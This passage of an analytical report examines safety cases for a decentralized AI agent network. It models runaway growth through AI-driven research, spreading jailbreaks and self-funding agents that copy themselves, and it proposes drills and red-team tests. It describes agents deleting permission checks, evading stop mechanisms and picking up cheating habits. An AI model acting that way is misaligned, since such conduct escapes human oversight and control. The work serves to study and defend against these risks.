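Protection against copying also makes the whole network harder to test. Nuclear engineers could switch off the safeguards of a small research reactor because they owned all of it. The equivalent for a network is a trial on a test copy, but if the protection works, nobody can make a faithful copy without the help of a large share of the operators. If those operators help, a complete copy will exist outside the live network, and someone will have to guard it and then prove that it has been deleted. The alternative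 is to test the live network on harmless targets. Reviewers would begin with a few operators and add more only if the results stayed within their predictions, so they could stop before the network reached a level of capability they did not know how to control.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the whole network below the danger level for harms that nobody can undo. For example, they could leave out the knowledge and tools needed to design a virus. A copy would then be no more dangerous in that field than the network itself, and the operators could argue that the network is unable to cause such harm, supported by tests of the largest and best-coordinated groups. For hacking, where defenders can repair much of the damage, the operators might accept a more capable network and rely on control.

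This would be difficult for Hyperon, because Goertzel's colleagues already use its logic engine to interpret biological data. They would have to separate the biological knowledge that helps develop medicines from the knowledge that helps someone make a virus spread. If they put the two in different agents, they would also need to test whether those agents could combine them.

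## Testing the claim that decentralization prevents runaway growth

A network that is already capable of causing a catastrophe becomes harder to control if its abilities grow faster than people can respond. Advocates of decentralization often argue that this cannot happen when nobody owns the whole system. Whether they are right depends on what is growing, because at least three feedback loops could produce runaway growth:

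- In the *research loop*, AI systems improve AI, and the better systems do the next round of research.
- In the *spreading loop*, agents copy themselves or pass on a behavior, and each new case can do the same.
- In the *competition loop*, an operator that lets AI make more of its decisions wins customers, its rivals follow, and people gradually lose control.

A safety case needs a separate claim for each loop, because dividing a system among many owners can slow one and speed up another.

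### AI that improves AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the research loop with an invented example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Discoveries then get harder, so the next doubling requires three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The doubling after that requires four and a half papers, which four AIs write in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. But if the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, the three doublings take two, three and four and a half months, and progress slows.

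The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses this with a formula from the economist Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−*d*)

*A* is the quality of the software and *L* is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent *d* measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves.

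Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, since doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − *d*), so each improvement speeds up the next if λ is greater than *d*, and growth slows down if λ is smaller.

Nobody knows whether λ or *d* is greater for AI research. Epoch AI's best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. The estimated ratio of λ to *d* for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it was probably below 1, the threshold for acceleration. In four other fields, including image recognition, the central estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts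 the ratio for AI research between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes such estimates for relying on weak data and badly specified models.

The research loop could still be dangerous even with a ratio below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month and the ratio were 0.7, AI software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

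### Ten groups instead of one

Suppose ten groups divide a laboratory's AI researchers and chips equally and share nothing. Each group has a tenth of the effort, so its growth rate falls by a factor of 10^λ, which is about 3.2 if λ is 0.5. But *L* still rises in proportion to *A* within each group, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than *d*, the same condition as in the undivided laboratory.

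The table shows how long ten doublings would take if λ is 0.5 and the laboratory's first doubling takes one month.

| Who does the research | *d* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 0.4 | 1 month | 16 days | 7.5 months |
| Ten groups that share nothing | 0.4 | 3.2 months | 1.7 months | 24 months |
| One laboratory | 0.6 | 1 month | 1.9 months | 14 months |
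| Ten groups that share nothing | 0.6 | 3.2 months | 5.9 months | 44 months |

When *d* is 0.4, dividing the work gives people about 16 extra months before software is a thousand times better. That would be very useful, but each doubling still takes less time than the one before.

The delay from dividing the research also disappears if the groups share their results immediately and build on them together, because their combined effort then matches the original laboratory's. The open network Goertzel wants would lose this delay, because all its participants would continually update a shared model of the world.

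Advocates could reply that the formula leaves out experiments, which need a lot of computing. Forethought's later model includes this computing, which makes acceleration harder to achieve. But the effect is the same for one laboratory as for ten groups with a tenth of the chips each, and the groups are still 3.2 times slower. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) investigates how easily research labor can replace computing. If labor can't replace computing, most of the extra AI researchers will have to wait for their experiments, and growth will depend on the supply of chips.

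A shortage of chips could favor decentralization in one way. Some discoveries may need an experiment too large for any group with a tenth of the chips, and groups that share nothing would never make those discoveries. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a small group can discover everything a large one can, only more slowly.

Training time is another obstacle to runaway growth, because each new generation of AI could take months to train. Training would probably be slower on a decentralized network than in a laboratory, since the internet is slower than the connections inside a data center. But Forethought points out that better algorithms can shorten both experiments and training runs, so a safety case that relied on slow training would have to show that training will stay slow. A network could also lose this protection by installing faster connections, without any change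 in who controls it.

### How fast AI is improving in 2026

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the example network renewed its safety case every January, by December its agents could probably handle tasks ten times as long as those in the tests. This pace is fast, but it would count as acceleration in the formula's sense only if the doubling time kept getting shorter.

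More direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

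The research loop therefore seems to have started, at least weakly, while people still do part of the work. Evaluators would need similar access to a hundred operators' records to tell whether it had started in a network.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is probably so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the next model can benefit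 from any discoveries.

A *waiting period* for using new models in AI research would have a larger effect than a late training run. Amodei suggests that laws could require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland's group estimates that if all leading developers observed the longer period from January 2027, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. In the formula, a waiting period delays the moment when better software adds to the research effort, whereas a late training run leaves everyone else working as before.

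The example network could try to copy this by setting a 60-day time lock on any model that does AI research. But an operator could start using a new model on its own machines on the first day. If the operators shared their results, one operator's violation would speed up everyone's research. The safety case would need proof of which models each operator uses for research.

A delay is hard to verify even at one company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished training some models and was moving on to the next stage anyway.

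### Agents and behavior that spread

The spreading loop works like an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case on average and dies out if each causes fewer than one. Suppose each jailbroken agent in the example network contacts agents at three other operators, and the same jailbreak works on every agent with the same base model. Since 70 of the 100 operators use that model, each case causes about 2.1 new ones at first, and the number of jailbroken agents more than doubles at every step. If only 33 operators used the model, each case would cause 0.99 new ones, and the outbreak would slowly die out.

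Decentralization can therefore stop this loop if the operators are different enough from one another. A safety case would need to show more than a rule limiting each base model to a third of the votes, because 70 of the small operators together have just under a third and could all use the same model. The network would also need to limit the number of operators with the same model, or the number of other operators that each agent can contact. Using different models only partly protects against habits that agents can pick up by seeing another agent's work, such as the cheating Vaid studied.

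Agents could also multiply by paying for their own machines. Suppose an agent earns $120 a day and the machine it runs on costs $100 a day to rent. If every copy spends all it earns on running copies, their number grows by 20% a day and doubles in about four days. Eventually the copies would run out of customers or machines. A laboratory could stop them sooner by refusing to run them, but in an open network of 100 operators, an agent that 99 have refused could still rent a machine from the other one.

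### A hundred chances to make the same mistake

The more operators who can each take a dangerous step alone, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose each of the 100 operators in the example network has a 1% chance per year of running an unsafe experiment, such as letting an agent rewrite its own code without supervision. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one operator runs such an experiment in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, the same as the earlier figure for accepting a dangerous request.

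People can cause harm even when they mean well. If a hundred well-meaning people each judge whether an experiment is safe, and any of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper.

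The 63% matters a great deal if one failure can spread. If an unsafe experiment at any operator would release an agent that takes over machines across the network, the other 99 operators' caution would not protect them or anyone else.

The division among owners matters much less if the damage stays local. Suppose an unsafe experiment destroys only $10 million of the operator's own equipment. The network can expect about one such loss a year. A single laboratory that ran 100 equally risky experiments would expect the same, so dividing them among owners doesn't increase the expected loss. A local failure might even make the network safer if the other operators learn about it in time to cancel similar experiments.

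A safety case should therefore concentrate on the chance that a failure spreads.

| Chance that an unsafe experiment spreads | Yearly chance of at least one failure that spreads |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% |

The operators could also require approval from another operator before each risky experiment. If the second operator independently approved one unsafe experiment in 100, the chance of at least one unsafe experiment going ahead in the network would fall from 63% to about 1%. The network should choose the second operator at random, because otherwise someone planning a dangerous experiment could keep asking until an operator agreed.

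A harmful update passes only if every reviewer misses it, so it helps if reviewers judge independently and make different mistakes. But a single operator can run an unsafe experiment, so independent judgment makes such an experiment more likely. If all 100 operators relied on one model's advice, the yearly chance of an unsafe experiment would be only 1%, but all 100 might run it at once. The network would do better to keep operators' judgments independent but prevent any operator from acting alone.

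### Arguments for gradual growth, and replies

In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument against a sudden takeover by a single AI. He expects AI to improve through many small innovations in many places. Companies buy or copy one another's innovations, so no single project should suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

This is a good reason to doubt that one project will leave everyone else far behind, but it doesn't show that growth as a whole will be slow. Copying innovations removes the delay in the formula. Hanson himself, in *The Age of Em* (2016), imagines an economy of emulated human minds that doubles about once a month.

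Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an outcome with many AI powers might not last, and might not be good for people if it did. One power could later defeat or absorb the others. If none did, competition could force them all to give up whatever doesn't help them compete, including things that people value. Advocates of decentralization can answer that many roughly equal powers would watch one another and resist a takeover. That is a fairly good answer to the risk of one power taking over, but it doesn't address the effects of competition.

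Drexler's bounded services would remove the need for a single agent with broad goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in 2019 that this arrangement might not last. Some valuable jobs, such as running a company, are open-ended, and a single agent that can plan far ahead might do them better than services coordinated by people.

Developers have since moved some way in Ngo's direction and now sell agents that can work alone on long projects. This does not refute Drexler, because a long programming task still has an end. But somebody has to enforce the bounds on services in a decentralized network, since operators choose what to sell. Drexler also expects automated services to speed up AI research, so his design could reduce the danger from an agent's goals while leaving in place the feedback loop in which AI accelerates its own development.

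Goertzel argues that Hyperon would improve in small steps that people can follow, for example when one part of it proposes new programs and tests them. He doesn't claim to know how fast AI will improve, but writes that "Legible takeoff is safer takeoff, whatever its speed". A legible takeoff is probably safer than an illegible one at the same speed, but people also need time to act on what they read. If the operators need five days to notice a dangerous improvement and seven to vote, and a time lock adds two more, the network takes 14 days to respond. In one of Forethought's examples, with a ratio of 3, the software's first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. From the third doubling on, the software would double again before the network could finish responding.

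Goertzel also expects the network to stay ahead of any copy, because a copy "chases a target that keeps accelerating away from it". Under the formula, however, the network's lead may level off. Suppose a copy starts at the same level as the network but has a tenth as many machines and shares nothing with it. If λ is greater than *d*, the network's lead grows without limit. If *d* is greater, the lead approaches a fixed size. With λ at 0.5 and *d* at 1, the network would never be more than ten times ahead.

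The lead therefore keeps growing only if the network's growth does not slow down. A safety case that relies on this lead to protect against copies can't also assume that the network will improve slowly. Goertzel could reply that the lead might come from new participants, who add knowledge and machines that the formula leaves out. But the safety case would then need evidence that people keep joining and that the knowledge they add does not also reach the copy.

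### Competition and the loss of human control

Growth can be gradual and still leave people without control. In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate one department after another, including management, because automated companies work faster. These companies trade mostly with one another. Eventually they form a production system that nobody can stop and that uses up resources people need to live. No AI in this story plans a takeover. Replacing one company's AI with a better-behaved one would not help much, because a faster rival would take its business.

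*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument to culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and citizens have less power to make institutions do so.

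Decentralization can make this loop stronger. Suppose every operator in the example network has a person approve important decisions. One drops this step, which lets it cut prices by 10% and finish jobs in an hour instead of a day. If customers move to it, the others have to follow or lose business, even if all 100 would have preferred to keep human approval. A company with no close rivals could keep it without losing customers.

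Amodei describes an opposing force he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real, and that the method works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

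This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. The mechanism would be weaker in a network, because an operator that runs agents under a false name has few employees to recruit and little reputation to lose. Competition between laboratories also has the effect Critch fears. Amodei points out that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a significant competitive setback. The safety case should therefore compare the pressure inside the network with the pressure between laboratories, rather than assume that laboratories face none.

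### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose to control all three loops through the rules of the market where agents trade. They argue that many interacting agents may be "a more governable substrate" than one powerful AI, because regulators can observe and restrict transactions more easily than they can interpret a single system's reasoning.

Some of the rules would slow growth directly. Firewalls would divide the market into sections, so that an agent that runs code could call one that holds private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic limits would apply when an agent created new agents too quickly, acquired an unusual share of the computing power, or suddenly did much better on tests. In an emergency, the market could switch off tools that let agents modify themselves.

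Other rules would change what is profitable. A small tax on each transaction between agents would discourage them from flooding the network with requests. If the self-funding agent in the earlier example had to pay $25 a day in taxes, its costs would rise to $125 while it still earned $120, and the copies would dwindle instead of multiplying. Agents could also deposit money that they would lose if they caused harm, and insurers could charge more for riskier agents.

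Tomašev and colleagues recognize the competition loop as a problem of *adverse selection*. Safety checks take time and computing, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. In the example above, an operator that keeps human approval charges about 11% more than its rival, so certificates would work only if customers accepted the higher price and the longer wait. But customers may not pay to prevent harm to strangers, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

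| Loop | Market rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Automatic limits after a sudden jump in ability | Operators do the research on private machines and bring only the results to the market |
| Spreading | Firewalls, and limits on how fast agents create others | Agents communicate outside the market |
| Competition | Certificates, insurance, and taxes on harm | Careless operators sell to customers who don't ask for a certificate |

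All three failures involve activity outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and to link every agent to a legally identified owner. The ownership requirement conflicts with a network that anyone can join under any name. Separating the market also makes the agents less useful, because most of their value comes from affecting the outside world.

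The rules also need an enforcer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central parts of the market and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Their proposal is a reasonable way to control a system of many agents, but much of the safety would come from the enforcer, not from decentralization. A safety case that relies on market rules has to include the enforcer when it calculates the capture threshold.

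### Testing each loop

The operators could test the research loop by giving AI researchers a harmless problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model. One set of ten groups would share everything and another set would share nothing. Evaluators would record how much work each doubling of efficiency took. If each doubling took less than twice as much work as the last, even the groups that shared nothing would be on course to accelerate, and the safety case could claim at most that decentralization delays runaway growth. A small problem may not behave like frontier research, so this test could more easily refute than confirm a claim that growth must slow down.

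For the spreading loop, testers could give one operator's agent a harmless habit, such as ending each message with a certain word, and count how many other operators' agents adopt it directly from that agent. They should vary the starting operator between trials, because an agent that trades with 50 others will spread a habit more widely than one that trades with two. An average of more than one direct adoption in any well-connected part of the network would count against the claim, even if the network-wide average were lower.

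The competition loop is slower, so a short trial could easily miss it. Each month, the operators could publish the share of important decisions that a person approved, and whether operators that kept human approval were losing customers. They could also choose a few services at random, have people run them for a week without AI, and record what fails. If a hospital could do without its agents in January but not in December, people would have lost some of their power to switch the network off, even though the halt threshold had not changed.

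## A worked safety case and how to judge it

The operators of the example network can test who controls it, whether its parts fail together, what its agents can do in combination, and how fast it might grow. To make a safety case, they have to combine the results in one argument. Engineers often set out such an argument as a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that together imply it below, and the evidence for each at the bottom.

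### The claim tree

Suppose the operators want to claim that the network has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through anything that happens in it over the next year. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, counting all harm from one cause together. The limit is absolute because the network would run alongside closed laboratories instead of replacing them.

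The operators see four ways a catastrophe could begin. A small group could use the network for an attack, one fault could affect most operators at once, someone could assemble or copy a dangerous capability, or the agents could improve faster than people can correct them. The operators make one claim to rule out each. They doubt that these four claims alone can bring the risk below one in 10,000, so the top claim also depends on a fifth, that people could stop the network if something went wrong anyway.

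| Claim | Evidence offered | Strongest defeater | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is dispersed: no ten operators can change what the others run | Vote counts showing that a change takes at least 30 operators, and an outside firm's check of who owns each one | Whoever publishes software updates may be able to change every machine without a vote | Ten operators, including the five largest, spend a month trying to redirect the other ninety toward a harmless target |
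| Failures are independent: no single fault affects most of the network | The operators' separate machines, staff and reviewers | Seventy operators use one base model | Testers plant harmful changes and count those that every reviewer misses |
| Nobody can assemble or copy a dangerous capability | Failed attempts by selected groups of agents, and the splitting of the most valuable rules among all 100 operators | A thief who breaks into any one of 70 operators gets the whole base model | A red team with $10 million, a year and ten corrupt operators builds the best copy it can and tries the dangerous tasks |
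| Growth stays correctable | Time locks, automatic limits, and records of how fast the agents have improved | Operators can do AI research on private machines, where the limits don't apply | Testers secretly give one operator a harmless improvement and time how long the others take to notice and remove it |
| People can stop every agent within about an hour of an alarm | Three of seven guardians can order a stop, and the agents ask the ledger for permission every minute | An operator can delete the permission check | Observers hold an unannounced drill and time the last agent to stop |

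A bad result in any of these tests would refute the claim, but a good result would be weaker evidence because it would cover only the attackers, budgets and software tested.

Whoever writes a safety case should look for defeaters while building the tree. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows why with the example of an insulin pump. The developers first list three hazards, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before collecting any evidence, they ask what could be wrong with the list and learn from earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials, a hazard that even perfect evidence about the first three would not have revealed.

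Hawkins describes five ways to deal with a challenge. The developers can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give better reasons to trust the evidence, rely on a procedure that people follow during operation, or monitor for the problem. In the example network, the operators can deal with a deleted permission check through monitoring and drills. They have to change the network to deal with the shared base model, because 70 of them do use it and monitoring for shared failures would not prevent the first one.

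That change would make another claim harder to test. If the operators switched to a wider range of models, the number of kinds of agent might rise from 12 to 24. The number of groups of two, three or four kinds would then rise from 781 to 12,926. At an hour per group, the tests would take about 18 months instead of one.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five claims. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only 59% confident that all five are true, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59.

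The doubts may be related, though. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a more cautious method that adds them up. Five doubts of 10% add up to 50%, so the reviewer can be at least 50% confident in all five claims together, however the doubts are related. That confidence can't exceed 90%, the confidence in any one claim, and would be close to 90% if all the doubts had the same source, such as a suspicion that the operators had falsified their records.

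Then the reviewer learns that 70 operators use the same base model and lowers confidence in the independence claim to 30%. The total falls to about 20%. Even complete certainty about the other four claims would only raise it to 30%.

| Reviewer's confidence | All claims true, if the doubts are independent | Lowest possible figure |
|---|---|---|
| Five claims at 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Five claims at 90% | 59% | 50% |
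| Six claims at 90% | 53% | 40% |
| Four claims at 90% and one at 30% | 20% | 0% |

One of the six claims in the third row is easy to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby require a safety case to justify the step from the lower claims to the top one, which here means showing that the other five claims cover every way the network could cause a catastrophe. If the reviewer is 90% confident of that too, total confidence drops from 59% to 53%.

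A total of 20% means that the argument probably has a false step somewhere, so the reviewer has no good reason to believe the figure of one in 10,000. It does not mean that the network has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, because one of the claims could be false and the year could still pass without harm.

The percentages are also judgments, and another reviewer might choose different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against taking the totals literally. A large safety case might rest on 256 pieces of evidence, and a reviewer who was 99% confident in each would have a total below 8%. By that measure, airliners would be too unsafe to fly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the method underestimates such systems because, for example, an aircraft's control software recalculates its commands many times a second and usually corrects a small error within a few cycles. They use the totals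 mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. In the example network, the weak point is the shared base model, so the operators should spend any additional safety funding there first.

### The narrower claim that the evidence supports

The operators could make the network match the claim. If no more than 33 of them used any one base model, and the reviewers rarely all missed the same planted change, confidence in independence might rise again. Until then, they should make a claim that doesn't depend on it:

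*During the next year, no ten operators can change the models or software that the other ninety run unless more operators agree. Three of the seven guardians can stop every agent that runs the network's unmodified software within about an hour of an alarm.*

This requires only the first claim in the tree and a weaker version of the last, because it excludes agents whose operators have deleted the permission check. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in both together is 81% if the doubts are independent and at least 80% in any case.

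The operators should print the exclusions beside the claim. The claim doesn't cover faults or secret loyalties already in the base model, attacks that ten operators carry out with their own machines, customers who misuse the agents, stolen copies, or rapid growth. It also gives no probability of a catastrophe. It would be useful to a hospital that fears a few owners might secretly take over its agents, but not to a government deciding whether the network may run agents that can design a virus.

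### Why a clean record proves little

The operators might hope that several years without a disaster would make up for the missing evidence. Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then

chance of no catastrophe = *e*^(−*rn*)

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* years without a catastrophe, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* a year. After ten such years, the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or roughly one catastrophe every three years. To show that it is below one in 10,000 a year, the network would have to run for about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

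Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for the software in aircraft and power stations. They imagine an observer who begins with no opinion about how often a system fails. After *n* clean years, this observer should believe that

chance of *t* more clean years = *n* ÷ (*n* + *t*)

After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of another ten is only 50%. The observer would need 9,999 such years for the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year to fall to one in 10,000. This is a third of the other estimate, but just as unattainable.

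The operators can't shorten the wait by counting themselves as separate systems. Even a hundred independent systems would need 300 years, and 70 of these operators share a model. Simulation helps more. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. A simulated network would also lack real attackers, who look for weaknesses that its designers missed.

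Changes to the network make its record even less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures afterward would show that it had not. If the example network updates its software every month, no version has more than a month's record. By the 3/*n* rule, one clean month supports only the claim that the rate is below 36 catastrophes a year.

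Some faults also cause errors only very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A system with many such faults could easily run for a decade without any of them causing an error.

A clean record is more useful when a reviewer already has strong reasons to trust the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine confidence that a system has no serious faults with a period of safe operation, but that confidence has to exceed 90% before the method gives useful results. Confidence in the example network is 20%, which is far too low for the method to be useful.

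How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence available. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini object to being cited for a fixed limit that applies to every system, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

### What a bad safety case looks like

A long record of safe operation can also make people careless about the safety case. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturers had finished its safety case the year before.

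The *Nimrod Review* of 2009, by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

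Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the air force left the safety case entirely to the manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed. The manufacturers handed it over during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper solution.

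Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Several of them could easily appear in a safety case for a decentralized network.

| Fault in military safety cases | How it might appear in a network |
|---|---|
| The authors assume that the system is safe | They argue that five years have passed without a disaster |
| Consultants with little practical knowledge write the document | The author has never run one of the network's machines, and the small operators have never seen the draft |
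| Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Forty pages cover token theft and one covers the shared base model |
| Auditors check procedures instead of substance | An auditor confirms that a vote took place but not who owns the voters |
| The document describes the original design and ignores aging | It lists 100 separate operators after several have merged |
| Nobody uses it after approval | The operators last opened it on the day the network started |

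Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that complicated diagrams can make both creators and readers overconfident. A tidy claim tree can do the same. The five claims for the example network fit neatly into a table, but the shared base model makes one of them unconvincing.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that the safety case method itself is flawed, because people can always produce an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, those who set out to prove safety notice the evidence that supports them and interpret the rest to fit. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

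She would rather have analysts search for ways the system could cause harm. When a team used her method, STPA, on a new American missile defense system, they found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that the military delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. An author trying to prove the system safe would have had little reason to look for them.

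Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating North Sea oil platforms for the British government, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gives no source for this and that the published North Sea data don't support it. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why Britain and Australia have regulators who challenge each safety case rigorously. He also points out that fixed rules have the same weakness, since it is just as hard to prove that following them makes a system safe. He cites a 2003 review which found that writing a safety case had made some companies examine their operations systematically for the first time.

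Other defenders concede more. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject the assumption that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously and call the evidence for the method's value poor. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Hawkins thinks better practice can reduce it. He wants authors to challenge each level of their own argument, record every challenge, and then submit the work to independent reviewers.

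Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", so his inquiry is weaker support for Leveson than she suggests. He recommended keeping them under the name "risk cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea of risk cases.

The defenders have a good answer to Leveson's objection for industries with a strong regulator. Decentralized AI has no such regulator, and the operators would profit from a favorable review, so the objection is stronger here than for North Sea oil. The network would need critics whom the operators can't dismiss, with a duty like that of the colleague who writes the dissenting report at OpenAI.

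### Checking that the case covers the whole system

Even an honest author can leave out a kind of harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check for such omissions. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the people and institutions around the system. A grounded one uses established safety engineering, for example by starting from hazards. The BIG argument has four parts, which a reviewer can compare with the five claims for the example network.

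| Part of the BIG argument | Question for the network | Do the five claims answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Have the people who bear the risks, or their representatives, accepted the trade-offs? | No. For example, pooled records would help monitoring but might expose patients' data |
| The wider system | Do backups, monitoring and human control deal with the hazards where people use the agents? | Partly. They cover voting, stopping and growth, but not how a hospital uses an agent's advice |
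| Models built for one purpose | Did the developers train and test each specialist model on suitable data? | No |
| General-purpose models | Could the base model do something dangerous, and do its safeguards work? | Partly. They cover its abilities but not whether it has the goals its developers intended |

The third row shows a serious gap. Suppose one operator sells 600 hospitals an agent that recommends drug doses. The agent recommends slightly too much of a common drug for patients with weak kidneys, and over a year this causes one extra death for every ten hospitals. That makes 60 deaths, which counts as a catastrophe under the top claim.

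All five lower claims could still be true. Control stayed dispersed, only one operator had the fault, nobody assembled or copied anything, and nothing grew. People could have stopped the agent within an hour, but nobody raised an alarm because the deaths were spread over 600 hospitals. The five claims therefore don't imply the top one. A reviewer who had been 90% confident that they covered everything should lower that to nearly zero until the operators add claims about each agent's ordinary work and the base model's goals.

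### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer could begin with these questions:

1. What result would prove the top claim false? If the authors can't name one, the claim is too vague to review.
2. Who wrote the safety case, and did the people who run the machines help? Ask three small operators, chosen at random, what it requires them to do.
3. Why is each piece of evidence enough for its claim? The reviewer should be able to explain this without repeating the authors' words.
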